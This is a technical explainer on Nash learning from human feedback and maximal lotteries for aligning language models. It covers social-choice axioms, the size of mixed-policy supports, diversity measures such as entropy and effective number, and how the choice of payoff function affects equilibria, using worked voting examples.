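A language model can produce too many responses to list, but a developer can apply the linear programme to a sample. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) describes one such method, Best-of-Nash. For each prompt, it draws N responses from the reference policy, uses a preference model to estimate P(y ≻ y') for each pair, solves the linear programme, and draws the final response from the resulting mixture. The common alternative, best-of-N, scores the N responses with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. With 16 samples, Best-of-Nash needs 120 pairwise estimates, while best-of-N needs 16 scores. The Best-of-Nash guarantee covers only the sampled responses, so a response outside the sample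 could still beat the mixture.

### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists studied this mixture long before it was used for language models. Germain Kreweras proposed a version in 1965. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, independently developed it as an election procedure in which the ballots determine a lottery over the candidates and a draw from the lottery selects the winner. A lottery is maximal if its average majority margin against every other lottery is zero or more. For a single prompt with a finite list of responses and no KL penalty, this is equivalent to winning at least half the time against every other lottery, so the maximal lotteries are exactly the NLHF solutions.

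Kreweras's version uses only which side won each majority vote, not the margin. For the town, it gives each response a probability of 1/3 as long as the majorities form a cycle, whatever the group sizes. Fishburn's procedure allows either version, and NLHF with the raw preference as payoff matches the version that uses margins.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the equivalence still holds when some people are indifferent between two responses, if each indifferent person counts as half a vote for either response. Comparison data meet this condition automatically when indifferent annotators choose at random. If those annotators tend to choose whichever response appears first, the data won't meet it unless the developer randomises the order.

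The same paper tests the three-way cycle on a small scale. The researchers generated 2,048 comparisons from a population with equal groups whose preferences over red, green and blue form a cycle, and used them to fine-tune Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. When trained with a method from the NLHF family, the model produced each colour about a third of the time. When trained with RLHF, it settled on green, although nothing in the population's preferences favoured that colour.

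#### Arrow's conditions

Much of the support for maximal lotteries comes from axioms, general conditions that a good rule should meet. The best-known result about such conditions is Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem, which concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more alternatives into a group ranking. Arrow required that the group prefer x to y whenever everyone does (Pareto optimality), and that the group's comparison of x and y depend only on how individuals compare those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). He showed that the only rules meeting both conditions make one person a dictator.

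Arrow also required the group's preferences to be transitive, so if the group prefers x to y and y to z, it must prefer x to z. Brandl and Brandt drop this requirement, allow mixtures as outcomes and treat all people equally. Exactly one rule then meets Arrow's other conditions. Under this rule, two mixtures are compared by drawing an alternative from each and a person at random. The better mixture is the one more likely to produce the alternative that person prefers. This is the NLHF payoff, and the mixtures that no other mixture beats are the maximal lotteries.

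The result assumes that individuals also compare mixtures by how often each one gives them the better alternative. A resident who ranks the park first, housing second and the market third would then prefer a 2/3 chance of the park and a 1/3 chance of the market to guaranteed housing, however much they dislike the market. Many real people with that ranking would choose guaranteed housing if they disliked the market enough.

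Independence makes a visible difference in trained models. In the *Jackpot!* simulation of five labellers described earlier, RLHF failed to choose the majority-preferred response until the researchers removed the alternative that nobody ranked first. The method based on maximal lotteries chose the majority-preferred response with and without that alternative.

#### Merging groups and adding variants

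Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, start from two other axioms:

- **Population-consistency:** if two separate groups of people would each choose the same lottery, the combined group should choose it too.
- **Composition-consistency:** if everyone ranks several variants of an alternative next to one another, adding variants should not change the probabilities of the other alternatives. The variants should share their probability in the same proportions as if they were the only options.

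They prove that, under mild conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both axioms, and that no deterministic rule does. In the proof, they describe a population by the share of people with each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the proof to a finite number of voters.

The town example shows how adding variants of a response can change which response RLHF rewards most. With three responses and every pair compared equally often, housing has the highest average pairwise preference, 57.5% against 55% for the park, so RLHF gives it the highest reward. We then split housing into flats and terraced houses. Every resident ranks the two next to each other, and 55% prefer flats. The park's average rises to 58.3% because it beats both variants, while flats average 56.7%. The park now gets the highest reward, although nobody's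 view of it has changed. The maximal lottery still gives the park a probability of 0.6 and the market 0.3, and it gives flats all of housing's 0.1.

Real paraphrases rarely meet the definition exactly, because some people will rank another response between two versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues warn that the axiom covers only exact clones. A near-duplicate can change the lottery however close it is to the original, so the axiom protects generated text less than the example suggests.

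Random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and gives their first choice, mixes more often. The next table compares it with the maximal lottery and with choosing the response that has the highest average pairwise preference, the quantity that determines the RLHF reward order. The properties come from Brandt's survey and assume strict rankings.

| | Maximal lottery | Random dictatorship | Highest average preference |
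|---|---|---|---|
| Result for the town (park, housing, market) | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.2 | housing |
| Always selects a majority-preferred response | yes | no | no |
| Population-consistent | yes | yes | yes |
| Other responses unaffected by clones | yes | yes | no |
| Composition-consistent | yes | no | no |
| Nobody can gain by misreporting | no | yes | no |

The main weakness of maximal lotteries in this comparison is that an annotator who understood the method could sometimes shift the mixture in their favour by lying about their preferences. According to Brandl and colleagues, this cannot happen when a majority-preferred response exists, so the risk arises only when the policy mixes.

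Random dictatorship gives every group a share but satisfies fewer people on average than majority rule when there is a clear majority. In Brandt's example, two people prefer a to b and one prefers b. Always choosing a satisfies 2/3 of them, while drawing in proportion to support satisfies an average of 5/9.

#### A guarantee about satisfaction

Halpern and colleagues also report a result about average satisfaction. Suppose each annotator has a hidden satisfaction score between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses between two responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the score difference multiplied by η. A larger η makes the choice depend more sharply on the scores. The scores can't be recovered from pairwise shares, so any method based on them may miss the response with the highest average satisfaction. A method's distortion is the largest factor by which it can fall short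 of that maximum.

When η is large, maximal lotteries have a distortion of at most about η/2, and no method that uses one comparison per annotator can do better. RLHF without a KL penalty has a worst-case distortion of at least about η. These bounds favour mixing, but the guarantee for maximal lotteries is weak when people choose very consistently, because the bound grows with η.

### The case for mixing

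In the town with groups of 45%, 35% and 20%, every fixed recommendation goes against a majority. If the model recommends the park, 55% of residents would rather have the market. If it recommends housing, 65% would rather have the park, and if it recommends the market, 80% would rather have housing.

Something other than majority preference therefore has to decide between the three. One simple method compares two responses and then compares the winner with the third. If it starts with the park and housing, the park wins and then loses to the market. If it starts with housing and the market, the park wins, and if it starts with the market and the park, housing wins. The response compared last always wins, so the order of comparison determines the result.

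The argument is strongest when the groups are equal. Brandl and colleagues start from an even split between two alternatives, where any fixed choice must favour either some people or one of the alternatives. A symmetric cycle raises the same problem. If we replace park with housing, housing with market and market with park throughout the three rankings, we get the same three rankings, so the residents' preferences give no reason to favour any one response, and only the equal mixture treats the responses alike.

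When the groups are unequal, not every fixed choice is arbitrary. A method called ranked pairs accepts majorities from largest to smallest and discards any that would complete a cycle. In the town, it accepts the 80% and 65% majorities, discards the 55% one and selects the park, which is a sensible compromise. As Brandl and Brandt noted in 2026, ranked pairs selects a majority-preferred response whenever there is one and is not affected by clones. No non-random rule that always selects a majority-preferred response when one exists can also be population-consistent, so the axiomatic case against ranked pairs depends on how much population-consistency is worth. A developer who pools comparisons from several countries has a reason to want it, since a policy that suits each country should also suit them together. That reason is weaker for a developer with a single panel of annotators.

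### One draw for each user

Each user receives only one response drawn from the mixture. In the town, 30% of users would be told to build a market, even though 80% of residents would prefer housing. Brandt acknowledges that a lottery can leave a majority dissatisfied after the draw. The model can offer good arguments for a market, but it is only by chance that one user hears about the market and the next about the park.

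The problem isn't limited to what happens after the draw. Brandt points out that the guarantee concerns the expected number of people who prefer one result to another. Suppose instead that each resident compares the whole mixture with the certainty of a market, and favours whichever is more likely to give them the better result:

| Group | Share of residents | Chance mixture is better | Chance mixture is worse | Share × difference |
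|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 0.7 | 0 | +0.315 |
| B | 35% | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.175 |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.7 | −0.140 |

Groups B and C, 55% of the town, would vote to replace the mixture with a market. The last column still sums to zero, as the 50% win rate requires, because the mixture's advantage for group A is larger than its disadvantage for group B. When no response is majority-preferred, some majority can overturn any mixture in a vote of this kind. The equilibrium is therefore unbeaten only on average over both draws and people.

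That average means more when there are many draws. Brandl and colleagues think lotteries are unsuitable for electing a president but reasonable for frequent, low-stakes choices, such as where a group of colleagues has lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next. A deployed model often makes choices of this second kind. If 1,000 residents ask about the lot, about 600 hear about the park, 100 about housing and 300 about the market. If they compared their answers with those of a model that always recommends a market, each model would win about half the comparisons. A town council that asks once and acts on the answer gets no such averaging, so the objection still holds for that kind of decision.

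People might not accept the draw even if it is fair. Brandl and colleagues quote the political scientists Felsenthal and Machover, who thought no procedure could be fairer than maximal lotteries but doubted that every society would accept so much chance in public decisions, and recommended consulting the public first.

Sometimes the proportions can be used without a draw, so nobody risks an unlucky result. The hundred delegates can divide the budget by taking 1/6 of proposal A, 1/6 of B and 2/3 of C, which gives education 25% of the money and health 30%. A vacant lot is harder to divide, but a model can describe all three options in a single answer, and Halpern and colleagues list such combined answers among the ways to represent disagreement. Developers can include them among the candidates in the preference game. If a majority prefers the combined answer to each single recommendation, it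 is majority-preferred, and the equilibrium gives it all the probability.

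## Counting the responses in a mixture

Shi and colleagues define a mixed policy only by its support, the set of responses it gives positive probability. A Nash solution is mixed if its support has more than one response. In the town with groups of 45%, 35% and 20%, the equilibrium has three responses in its support, while a policy that always recommends the park has one.

This low threshold keeps proofs short, because showing that every solution is mixed only requires ruling out the n policies that always give the same response. When no response is majority-preferred, none of these policies can be a solution, since each loses to some other response. The proof doesn't involve calculating the equilibrium probabilities. Shi and colleagues use similar reasoning for other payoffs, where those probabilities may have no simple formula. Under a stricter definition, such as one requiring at least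 two responses with 5% probability each, whether a solution counted as mixed would depend on the sizes of the majorities as well as their directions.

The drawback is that the definition excludes only complete collapse. Shi and colleagues themselves conclude that mixing preserves diversity "at least partially".

### Possible sizes of the support

Without ties, the support can't contain exactly two responses, because one would beat the other. Against the stronger one, the mixture would score 1/2 when it produced that same response and less than 1/2 when it produced the weaker one, so it would lose overall. A mixed solution therefore has at least three responses, as Liu and colleagues note.

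If an odd number of annotators each give a strict ranking, the support is also odd. The reason is arithmetic:

- Every majority margin, counted in annotators, is an odd number. With five annotators it is 5, 3 or 1.
- An equilibrium mixture ties with every response in its own support. It scores 1/2 against itself, which is an average of its scores against those responses, and none of those scores is below 1/2.
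- These ties are linear equations in the probabilities, with the margins as coefficients. The coefficients are odd except for zeros on the diagonal. For an even number of responses, this makes the determinant odd and therefore not zero, so the equations hold only if every probability is zero.

Voting theorists call the support of this equilibrium the bipartisan set. According to *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (2020), Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton proved in the 1990s that the equilibrium is unique when only the direction of each majority counts, as did Fisher and Ryan independently. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton later extended the result to odd margins of any size. Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, shows that the support contains an odd number of responses whenever the equilibrium is unique.

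The no-tie assumption doesn't by itself guarantee a support of odd size. Suppose y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1, each with 60%, while y4 beats y1 with 70% but gets only 40% against y2 and y3. No pair is tied, but (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) and (1/4, 1/2, 0, 1/4) are both equilibria, and any mixture of the two has a support of four. When there are several equilibria, Khalaf and colleagues define the bipartisan set as all responses that have positive probability in at least one of them, which here means all four. Several equilibria can only exist when margins cancel exactly, and *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the tables of margins where this happens as negligible.

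### Support and the Smith set

With the raw preference as payoff, the support always lies inside the Smith set, although some other payoffs can put probability outside it. If the Smith set has three members, the support must contain all of them, because it can have neither one response nor two. A larger Smith set can have members with no probability at all, like proposal D in the budget example. Liu and colleagues give another case:

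| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| y2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| y3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| y4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Here y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3, y3 beats y4, and y4 beats y1, so all four responses belong to the Smith set. But the only equilibrium gives y1, y2, and y3 probability 1/3 each and y4 probability 0. This mixture ties with each of the first three responses and beats y4 5/9 of the time, so adding any y4 would weaken it.

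Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, use a set of three rankings that produces exactly these majorities. In the table's notation, with three equal groups, the rankings are:

| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y3 | y4 | y1 | y2 |
| 2 | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
| 3 | y2 | y4 | y3 | y1 |

Two thirds of these people rank y4 second, more than rank any other response second, but the policy never produces it. With an odd number of annotators, the policy always leaves out one member of a four-member Smith set, because the number of responses it gives positive probability must be odd.

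### Support size in random games

Liu and colleagues point out that if the direction of each majority is random, the Smith set almost always contains every response once the list is long. They take this as a sign that NLHF could preserve preferences for every single response. Brandl's main theorem makes that look unlikely. It applies to random games in which the equilibrium is almost always unique and reversing every result between one group of responses and the rest leaves the probabilities unchanged. Tossing a fair coin for each majority meets both conditions. Every set with an odd number of responses then has the same chance of being the support, namely

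1/2^(n − 1)

There are 2^(n − 1) such sets, so these chances add up to 1. On average, the support contains half the responses. *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* (2013) also notes this contrast with the Smith set. With 21 responses, the chance that all of them are in the support is about one in a million.

Coin tosses are a poor model of people, however. When majorities come from rankings, a response that happens to rank well tends to win many comparisons at once, which makes large supports rarer. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker simulated populations of 501 voters, treating every way of distributing the voters over the possible rankings as equally likely. The table compares their results for the version of maximal lotteries that matches NLHF with the sizes that Brandl's formula gives for coin tosses:

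| Number of responses | Source of majorities | Support of 1 | Support of 3 | Support of 5 | Support of 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | coin tosses | 31% | 63% | 6% | – |
| 5 | simulated voters | 75% | 25% | under 1% | – |
| 11 | coin tosses | 1% | 16% | 45% | 38% |
| 11 | simulated voters | 48% | 44% | 8% | under 1% |
| 21 | coin tosses | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% | 98% |
| 21 | simulated voters | 31% | 48% | 18% | 3% |

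With 21 options, the support in the simulations contained 2.87 options on average. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker expect even smaller numbers in real elections, because real populations have a majority-preferred option more often than the simulated ones. A language model can produce far more than 21 responses, so its equilibrium could have a larger support. But a developer who solves the game on a sample of 10 or 20 responses per prompt can reasonably expect one to five responses in the mixture.

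### Nearly pure mixtures

A mixture can have a support of three and still give one response almost all the probability. Suppose 50.05% of the town prefers the park to housing, 99.9% prefers housing to the market, and 50.05% prefers the market to the park. The margins are 0.1, 99.8 and 0.1 percentage points, so the formula for three responses gives the park a probability of 0.998 and the other two 0.001 each. This is a mixed strategy by definition, but someone who asked the model 100 times would have about an 82% chance of getting the park every time.

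If everyone has a strict ranking, only one population fits these majorities:

| Share of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | How often they get their first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.95% | park | housing | market | 99.8% |
| 49.95% | housing | market | park | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | market | park | housing | 0.1% |

The two large groups are the same size, but one nearly always gets its first choice and the other nearly always gets its last. The theorem that the equilibrium is mixed holds here, but half the town gains almost nothing from the mixing.

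Brandl, Brandt and Stricker describe a milder case, in which 49 people rank *c*, *a*, *b*, 48 rank *a*, *b*, *c*, and 3 rank *b*, *c*, *a*. The mixture assigns probability 0.94 to *c*, 0.04 to *b* and 0.02 to *a*. So *a* is half as likely as *b*, even though 48 people rank *a* first and only 3 rank *b* first.

An even mixture isn't necessarily better. Kreweras's version, which ignores the sizes of majorities, gives each option 1/3 in this example. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker object that b then wins a third of the time even though 97 of the 100 people prefer a to b.

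### Trained models have no zeros

The definition also fails when we apply it literally to a trained language model. A model builds its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Exponentials are always positive, so every token has some probability at every step, and so does every string up to the maximum length. The support of the model's policy is therefore enormous both before and after training, so a model counts as mixed even if RLHF has collapsed it onto one answer.

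Decoding settings can change the size of the support. If the software always picks the most probable token, the support contains one response, whatever the model has learned. If it discards tokens below some cut-off, the support depends on the cut-off. The theorems about support apply to the exact equilibrium. A developer checking whether a particular model has collapsed needs a measure that rare strings barely affect.

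### Paraphrases and clones

The size of a mixture's support is the number of strings it contains, and many strings can express the same opinion. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* treats every possible string up to a maximum length as a separate alternative, so a policy that alternates between two wordings of the park recommendation counts as mixed. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions of an answer among the candidates can depend as much on how developers sampled and filtered the candidates as on what people prefer.

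As described earlier, composition-consistency gives partial protection when everyone ranks the versions of an answer next to one another. The probability of each version is then

(probability of the original answer) × (probability of the version in a game among the versions alone)

*Computing Possible and Necessary Equilibrium Actions (and Bipartisan Set Winners)* (2021) states the same product rule for games that use only the direction of each majority.

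In the town with groups of 45%, 35% and 20%, suppose the model has three wordings of the park recommendation, and the majorities among them form a cycle with equal margins. Each wording gets a third of the park's 0.6:

| Response | Probability |
|---|---|
| park, wording 1 | 0.2 |
| park, wording 2 | 0.2 |
| park, wording 3 | 0.2 |
| market | 0.3 |
| housing | 0.1 |

The support has grown from three strings to five, but residents are as likely as before to hear about each use of the lot. The axiom keeps the probability of each opinion the same but doesn't limit the number of strings. If one of the three wordings were majority-preferred among them, it would have the whole 0.6 and the support would stay at three.

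When people are evenly split between two wordings, any division of the park's 0.6 probability between them is an equilibrium, so the number of strings in the mixture isn't well defined.

Khalaf and colleagues prove a related result about inferior versions of an answer, as part of their work on a more cautious variant of the maximal lottery. Suppose a clumsy rewording does no better than the original against any opponent. Moving its probability to the original never lowers the mixture's win rate, so the rewording doesn't affect how much probability the other answers get. This result covers many poor paraphrases, but not near-duplicates that do better than the original against some opponents and worse against others.

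### Entropy and the effective number of responses

Brandl, Brandt and Stricker call support size a rather crude measure because it ignores how large the probabilities are, and they report Shannon entropy as well:

H = −Σ p(y) · log p(y), summed over all responses

The entropy H of a policy over n responses is zero for a pure policy and highest when all the responses are equally likely. Dividing H by its maximum, log n, gives a score from 0 to 1. Alternatively, exp(H), with H computed using natural logarithms, gives an effective number of responses, which is exactly k for a mixture of k equally likely responses.

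A simpler measure is the effective number of responses,

1/Σ p(y)²

The sum in the denominator is the probability that two independent draws give the same response. If two users get the same answer a quarter of the time, the policy is as varied as one with four equally likely answers. Here are the three measures for several policies:

| Policy | Support | 1/Σp² | exp(H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
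| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 3 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 (three park wordings) | 5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 0.94, 0.04, 0.02 | 3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.998, 0.001, 0.001 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 on one string, the rest spread evenly over a million others | 1,000,001 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Both measures are low for the nearly pure mixture, and the long tail of improbable strings has little effect on either. Entropy gives more weight to rare responses, which could help if the concern is whether small minorities appear at all. The effective number is easier to explain and, as shown below, easier to estimate.

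Both measures count paraphrases of the same opinion as separate responses. Splitting the park response into three wordings raises the effective number from 2.2 to 4.5 without adding an opinion. Adding up the probabilities of all the strings that express the same opinion, then applying the formula to the totals, brings the number back to 2.2.

### Estimating the number from samples

For a real model, nobody can list the strings, let alone add up their probabilities. A developer can instead draw N responses to one prompt, with the same decoding settings that users get, and sort them into groups by meaning. If group g contains N_g of the responses, the share of pairs that fall in the same group is

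Σ N_g(N_g − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

and one divided by this share estimates the effective number of opinions. Suppose 100 samples contain 60 recommendations for a park, 10 for housing and 30 for a market. Of the 4,950 pairs, 1,770 + 45 + 435 = 2,250 match. That is 45%, so the estimate is 2.2.

Squaring the observed proportions would overstate how often two draws match, because it counts each sample as matching itself. The difference is negligible with 100 samples but matters with ten. If the model gave ten different opinions in ten draws, squaring would give an effective number of 10, while the pair formula would give a match rate of zero, which puts no upper limit on the effective number.

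We learn much less about the support from sampling, which can only show that the support contains the opinions drawn so far. A developer needs about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing an opinion with probability 0.001. Entropy is easier to estimate than support, but estimates from small samples tend to be too low because they leave out every opinion that hasn't appeared.

The hard part is deciding which responses mean the same thing. The pair formula helps because it only requires judging whether the two responses in each pair make the same recommendation. People can do this for a few hundred random pairs, and a language model can do it for more, for instance by checking whether each response implies the other. Errors in these judgements can bias the result. For the 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 mixture, missing one in ten true matches raises the estimate from 2.2 to 2.4, while wrongly matching one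 in ten of the different pairs lowers it to about 1.9.

Whether two responses count as the same opinion can depend on the question. Flats and terraced houses are one opinion if the question is how the lot should be used, and two if it is what to build. The developer should fix the level of detail before comparing models, since a finer grouping can raise the effective number but never lower it. Counting is also difficult when one response presents the park, housing and the market together. If the model always gives that response, the effective number is one, even though every user hears all three options.

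## Choosing the payoff and the continuity condition at an even split

In the preference game, producing y against y' has so far earned the share of people who prefer y, so a 60% majority earns 0.6. A developer could use a different payoff, such as the square of the share, its logarithm, or a fixed amount for any majority. Shi and colleagues cover all these options by applying a function Ψ to each share and solving

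max over π of min over π' of Σ π(y) · π'(y') · Ψ(P(y ≻ y')), summed over all pairs

With Ψ(t) = t, this is ordinary NLHF. Adding a constant to Ψ or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the solutions, so the examples below often shift the payoff to make a tie worth 0.

The choice of Ψ matters even to developers who want to use the plain share as the payoff. They never observe P(y ≻ y') for every pair, so they train a model to predict it, and its prediction errors change the payoff much as an unplanned Ψ would.

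When the payoff is the plain share, the two players are in identical positions. With other payoffs they may not be, because the second player tries to minimize the first player's payoff. The Nash solution is the first player's policy, which the developer deploys. The results again assume no ties and no KL penalty.

### Three conditions on the payoff

Shi and colleagues ask which functions Ψ guarantee each of three properties. Their conditions apply to every share t above 1/2, where 1 − t is the losing side's share in the same pair.

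| Guarantee | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | Ψ(1 − t) < Ψ(1/2) ≤ Ψ(t) | A loss pays less than a tie, and a win pays at least as much as a tie. |
| Condorcet consistency, plus a mixed solution whenever no response is majority-preferred | Ψ(1 − t) < Ψ(1/2) and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) | A loss pays less than a tie, and a win gains at least as much as the matching loss costs. |
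| Smith consistency | Ψ(1 − t) < Ψ(1/2) and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) | A loss pays less than a tie, and a win gains exactly as much as the matching loss costs. |

Gains and losses are relative to the payoff for a tie. For a 70–30 split, the gain is Ψ(0.7) − Ψ(0.5) and the loss is Ψ(0.5) − Ψ(0.3). Each condition in the table implies the one above it.

The earlier argument for the plain share also justifies the condition for Condorcet consistency. It only needs the majority-preferred response to get at least the tie payoff against every other response, and every other response to get less than the tie payoff against it. The sizes of the payoffs don't otherwise matter, so Ψ need not be increasing, and a 90% majority could give a smaller payoff than a 60% majority.

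The conditions for mixing and Smith consistency assume that Ψ is continuous at 1/2, meaning that the payoff approaches the payoff for a tie as the share approaches 1/2. Ψ can jump anywhere else. The assumption concerns only the payoff function. It is separate from whether the equilibrium changes gradually when the measured preferences change, and from the smoothness that Shi and colleagues assume in their theorem on preference matching.

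### Where the mixing proof uses continuity

The theorem on mixing is an "if and only if" statement, so its proof has two halves. The half showing that the condition is sufficient doesn't use continuity.

Suppose that no response is majority-preferred but that always producing some response y is a solution. Some other response beats y, and the opponent can produce it every time. The first player then gets less than the tie payoff, so the value of the game is below Ψ(1/2).

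But the first player could copy the opponent's equilibrium policy. When both players use the same policy, y_i against y_j is as likely as y_j against y_i. The payoffs from these two pairings sum to Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t), which by assumption is at least twice the tie payoff Ψ(1/2). Copying therefore gives an average payoff of at least Ψ(1/2), so the value can't be below Ψ(1/2). This contradiction rules out a pure solution.

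The other half shows that the condition is necessary. Shi and colleagues construct a game in which a payoff that breaks the inequality leads to a pure solution. Three responses form a cycle, each beating the next with share t. A fourth response loses to all three, with a share u just below 1/2:

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 1/2 | t | 1 − t | 1 − u |
| y2 | 1 − t | 1/2 | t | 1 − u |
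| y3 | t | 1 − t | 1/2 | 1 − u |
| y4 | u | u | u | 1/2 |

Suppose the opponent produces y1, y2 and y3 a third of the time each. Any response in the cycle then earns the average of a win, a loss and a tie:

A = [Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) + Ψ(1/2)] / 3

The fourth response, y4, earns Ψ(u) against this opponent and at least Ψ(u) against every other, since the only other possibility is a tie with itself. If A is no larger than Ψ(u), the first player can't do better than always producing y4, even though every other response beats it. A payoff that guarantees mixing must therefore make A greater than Ψ(u) for every u below 1/2.

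The argument uses continuity only in the last step, where u increases towards 1/2. If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, Ψ(u) approaches Ψ(1/2), so A must be at least Ψ(1/2). Multiplying both sides by 3 and then subtracting Ψ(1/2) gives the inequality in the table.

Since u approaches 1/2 only from below, this step does not use the payoffs for narrow majorities. The theorem would hold under the weaker assumption that the penalty for a narrow loss can be arbitrarily small. If even the narrowest loss carries a substantial penalty, the step fails, and a payoff can violate the inequality and still guarantee mixing.

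### A logarithmic payoff can select a losing response

The logarithm is a natural payoff to try because developers usually train preference models to maximise the logarithm of a predicted probability. It increases with the share, so it is Condorcet consistent. But it violates the mixing inequality for every uneven split, because log t + log(1 − t) = log(t(1 − t)), and t(1 − t) is largest at t = 1/2.

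In this example, each majority in the cycle is 90%, and a fourth response loses 60–40 to each of the three. The payoffs below use Ψ(t) = log t, shifted so that a tie has payoff 0. For comparison, they also include the plain share, shifted in the same way.

| Outcome | Share | Logarithmic payoff | Plain share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win within the cycle | 0.9 | +0.59 | +0.4 |
| Loss within the cycle | 0.1 | −1.61 | −0.4 |
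| Average of win, loss and tie | | −0.34 | 0 |
| Narrow loss of the fourth response | 0.4 | −0.22 | −0.1 |

With the logarithm, a heavy loss lowers the payoff nearly three times as much as the matching win raises it. Responses in the cycle average −0.34 against an opponent who mixes them equally, while the fourth response's payoff is never below −0.22. The only Nash solution is to produce the fourth response every time, even though 60% of people prefer any of the others to it. With the plain share, the wins and losses in the cycle cancel, so the solution is the equal mixture of y1, y2 and y3.

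A cycle with three 90% majorities can't come from people who each have a consistent ranking. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three majorities, so the three shares add up to at most 200%, and if they are equal, none can exceed two thirds. The theorem covers every table in which the two shares for each pair add up to 100%, including tables that consistent people couldn't produce. Cycles with larger majorities could still come from an inconsistent AI judge or a badly fitted preference model.

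The logarithm also fails with consistent people, but only when the fourth response loses very narrowly. Suppose the town with three equal groups, where each majority in the cycle is two thirds, adds the option of leaving the lot empty, and in each group 49% of residents rank it first and 51% rank it last. The empty lot then loses 51–49 to the park, housing and the market. The responses in the cycle average −0.039 and the empty lot earns −0.020, so the policy always recommends the empty lot, the only option that most residents rank last.

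The same problem can arise with any increasing, strictly concave payoff, such as the square root. The same change in the share then changes the payoff more when a response is losing than when it is winning, so a response that loses every comparison narrowly can score higher than one that wins some and loses others heavily.

### Mixing outside the Smith set

The square of the share is convex, so a win raises the payoff by more than the matching loss lowers it. The square therefore meets the condition for mixing but not the one for Smith consistency.

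Shi and colleagues' proof of the Smith condition reuses the four-response game to show that a win can't raise the payoff by less than a loss lowers it. To show that a win can't raise it by more, the proof uses six responses in two cycles of three. Every response in the upper cycle beats every response in the lower one, so only the upper cycle is in the Smith set. Here the upper cycle's majority over the lower one approaches 1/2 from above, so the full condition for Smith consistency relies on continuity from both sides.

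Suppose each cycle has 90% majorities and the upper cycle beats the lower 55–45. By symmetry, each player can spread probability evenly within a cycle, so the game reduces to choosing how often to use each cycle. With Ψ(t) = t², shifted so that a tie pays 0, the first player's payoffs are as follows:

| First player uses | Opponent uses upper cycle | Opponent uses lower cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Upper cycle | 0.107 | 0.053 |
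| Lower cycle | −0.048 | 0.107 |

When both players use the same cycle, the first player averages 0.107, because the big wins add more to the payoff than the big losses subtract. Narrowly beating the lower cycle yields only 0.053. The first player therefore wants to match the opponent's cycle, while the opponent wants to use the other one, so neither can settle on a single cycle.

If the first player uses the upper cycle with probability p, the opponent's two choices are equally good when

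0.107p − 0.048(1 − p) = 0.053p + 0.107(1 − p)

With unrounded payoffs, this gives p = 0.74. The solution is mixed, as the theorem guarantees, but it puts 26% of its probability outside the Smith set. Support size can therefore mislead in a second way. The policy's support has six responses instead of three, but the extra three are there because of the shape of the payoff, and most people prefer each of the other three to any of them.

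With consistent rankings, majorities within each cycle can be at most two thirds, so probability falls outside the Smith set only when the two cycles are fairly evenly matched. If the upper cycle beats the lower one 51–49, about 23% of the probability falls outside the Smith set. This share drops to zero once the upper cycle's majorities over the lower one reach about 60%.

At this equilibrium the opponent uses the upper cycle only 26% of the time, so the two players' policies differ. Liu and colleagues prove that, with the plain share as the payoff, if two policies form an equilibrium, each also forms an equilibrium with itself. This property, which lets one model play both sides during training, does not hold for the squared payoff.

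### Payoffs that meet all three conditions

The plain share meets all three conditions, since t + (1 − t) = 1. So do the log-odds,

Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t))

because swapping the two responses only changes the sign. A 90% win gains 2.20 and a 10% loss costs 2.20. In the four-response game with 90% majorities, the cycle averages 0 and the fourth response earns −0.41, so the solution is again the equal mixture of the three. In the game with two cycles, all the probability stays in the upper one.

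Using log-odds as the payoff connects the game to RLHF. If the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences exactly, the log-odds for a pair equal the difference in reward, r(y) − r(y'). The opponent's response then only subtracts an amount that the first player can't affect, so the best policy maximises expected reward, as RLHF without a KL penalty does. Shi and colleagues present the log-odds game as a natural generalisation of RLHF to preferences that don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. When majorities cycle, its equilibrium mixes responses, unlike standard RLHF. In practice, a developer would have to cap the log-odds, because they are infinite when everyone prefers the same response in a pair.

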